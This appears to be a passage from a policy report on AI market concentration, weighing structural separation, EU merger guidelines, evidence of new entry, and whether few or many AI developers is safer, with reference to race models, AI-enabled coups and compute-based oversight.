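Some scholars want to stop companies from owning several layers of the AI supply chain at once. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed separating some layers, requiring equal service for all customers, and providing publicly owned computing. Congress set a precedent for separation in 1906, when it barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because a railway that also sold coal had a reason to treat other coal sellers badly.

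The critics' best argument against a conduct rule is that, like a behavioural remedy, it leaves the incentive in place. A cloud company that also sells its own AI model gains whenever a rival model runs a little worse, whereas a company that sells only computing power wants every model to run well. The documents the FTC obtained support this, since they show that one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

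Consumer and anti-monopoly groups also want stricter merger control. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), written for the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups. That is a fair reply to claims that bigger companies always innovate more, though an average over many industries is weak evidence about a particular AI deal. The Open Markets Institute, an American research group that campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the draft guidelines for including entrenchment and giving more weight to dominance.

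Separation would have banned the investments that made OpenAI and Anthropic strong competitors to Google. It would also make Google choose between its chips, its cloud and its models, and designing them together may be part of why they are good. A narrower rule would let cloud companies invest but forbid them from demanding exclusivity or training on a partner's outputs. Anthropic raised billions without granting exclusivity, so such a rule might not deter much investment.

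### The case that there is enough entry

Other economists and lawyers think competition in AI is working. xAI began in 2023 and had models close to the leaders' within about two years. DeepSeek published a model in January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models, and anyone could download it. Companies with secure monopolies rarely cut prices as sharply as OpenAI did. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 16 months later it charged 15 cents, a 200th as much, for GPT-4o mini, which scored nearly as well on common tests.

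They also argue that vague rules discourage investment in start-ups, because founders and investors often count on selling to a larger company and cannot tell which sales the Commission will allow. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, told the Commission to narrow or omit any concept that firms could not use to predict a decision.

This argument is strong for models but weak for the layers beneath them. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's chips, which TSMC made with ASML's machines, and xAI needed billions of dollars for its Nvidia chips. New competitors in one layer can make the layer below more profitable without making it easier to enter. Nicolas Petit, Selcukhan Unekbas, Bowman Heiden and Pierre Regibeau argue in ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines* that dynamic competition, the rivalry to create new products, can be a reason to enforce the law rather than leave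 markets alone. If a market's future depends on who invents the next product, buying the most likely inventor does more damage than today's market shares suggest.

### Whether a few developers are safer than many

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about concentration for reasons that have little to do with prices. Some think a few developers would be easier to oversee and less likely to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. In its model, each team can skip safety work to move faster, and the fastest team wins. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps more than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

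Agreements are also harder to keep among many parties. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of honouring a promise to finish a safety test before release, two developers will both keep it 81% of the time, but ten will all keep it only 35% of the time. Once one developer breaks the promise, the others have a reason to break it too.

The opposing worry is about power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped coups in the past. Several developers of similar strength could expose or resist one another. The April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, saying that merger control helps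 to maintain "a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies". Having several suppliers also guards against more ordinary accidents, such as the outage at Change.

The argument for having few developers depends on someone overseeing them. Two companies can race as hard as five, and a government that depends on a single developer may struggle to regulate it strictly. The argument for many developers assumes that the extra ones will be careful, though each is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model.

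Concentration in chips may make AI easier to oversee. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, argues that governments can monitor AI through its hardware, because advanced chips can be detected and counted and come from very few suppliers. A government could use this method to watch large training runs whether there were three developers or 30. The drawback is that it also gives governments a reason to tolerate the dominant positions of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, since chips are easier to track when fewer companies supply them.

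Competition law is poorly placed to settle this debate. If two leading developers wanted to merge and said this would end a dangerous race, the Commission would ask whether the benefit was verifiable, whether it depended on the merger, and whether it went to the customers the merger would harm. A lower risk of disaster would benefit everybody, not those customers in particular, and would be very hard to verify. Developers that stayed separate but agreed to delay a release could face a cartel investigation unless lawmakers exempted them. Member states can block a merger or attach conditions to protect public security even if the Commission has no competition objection, but they cannot use that power to save a merger the Commission has prohibited.
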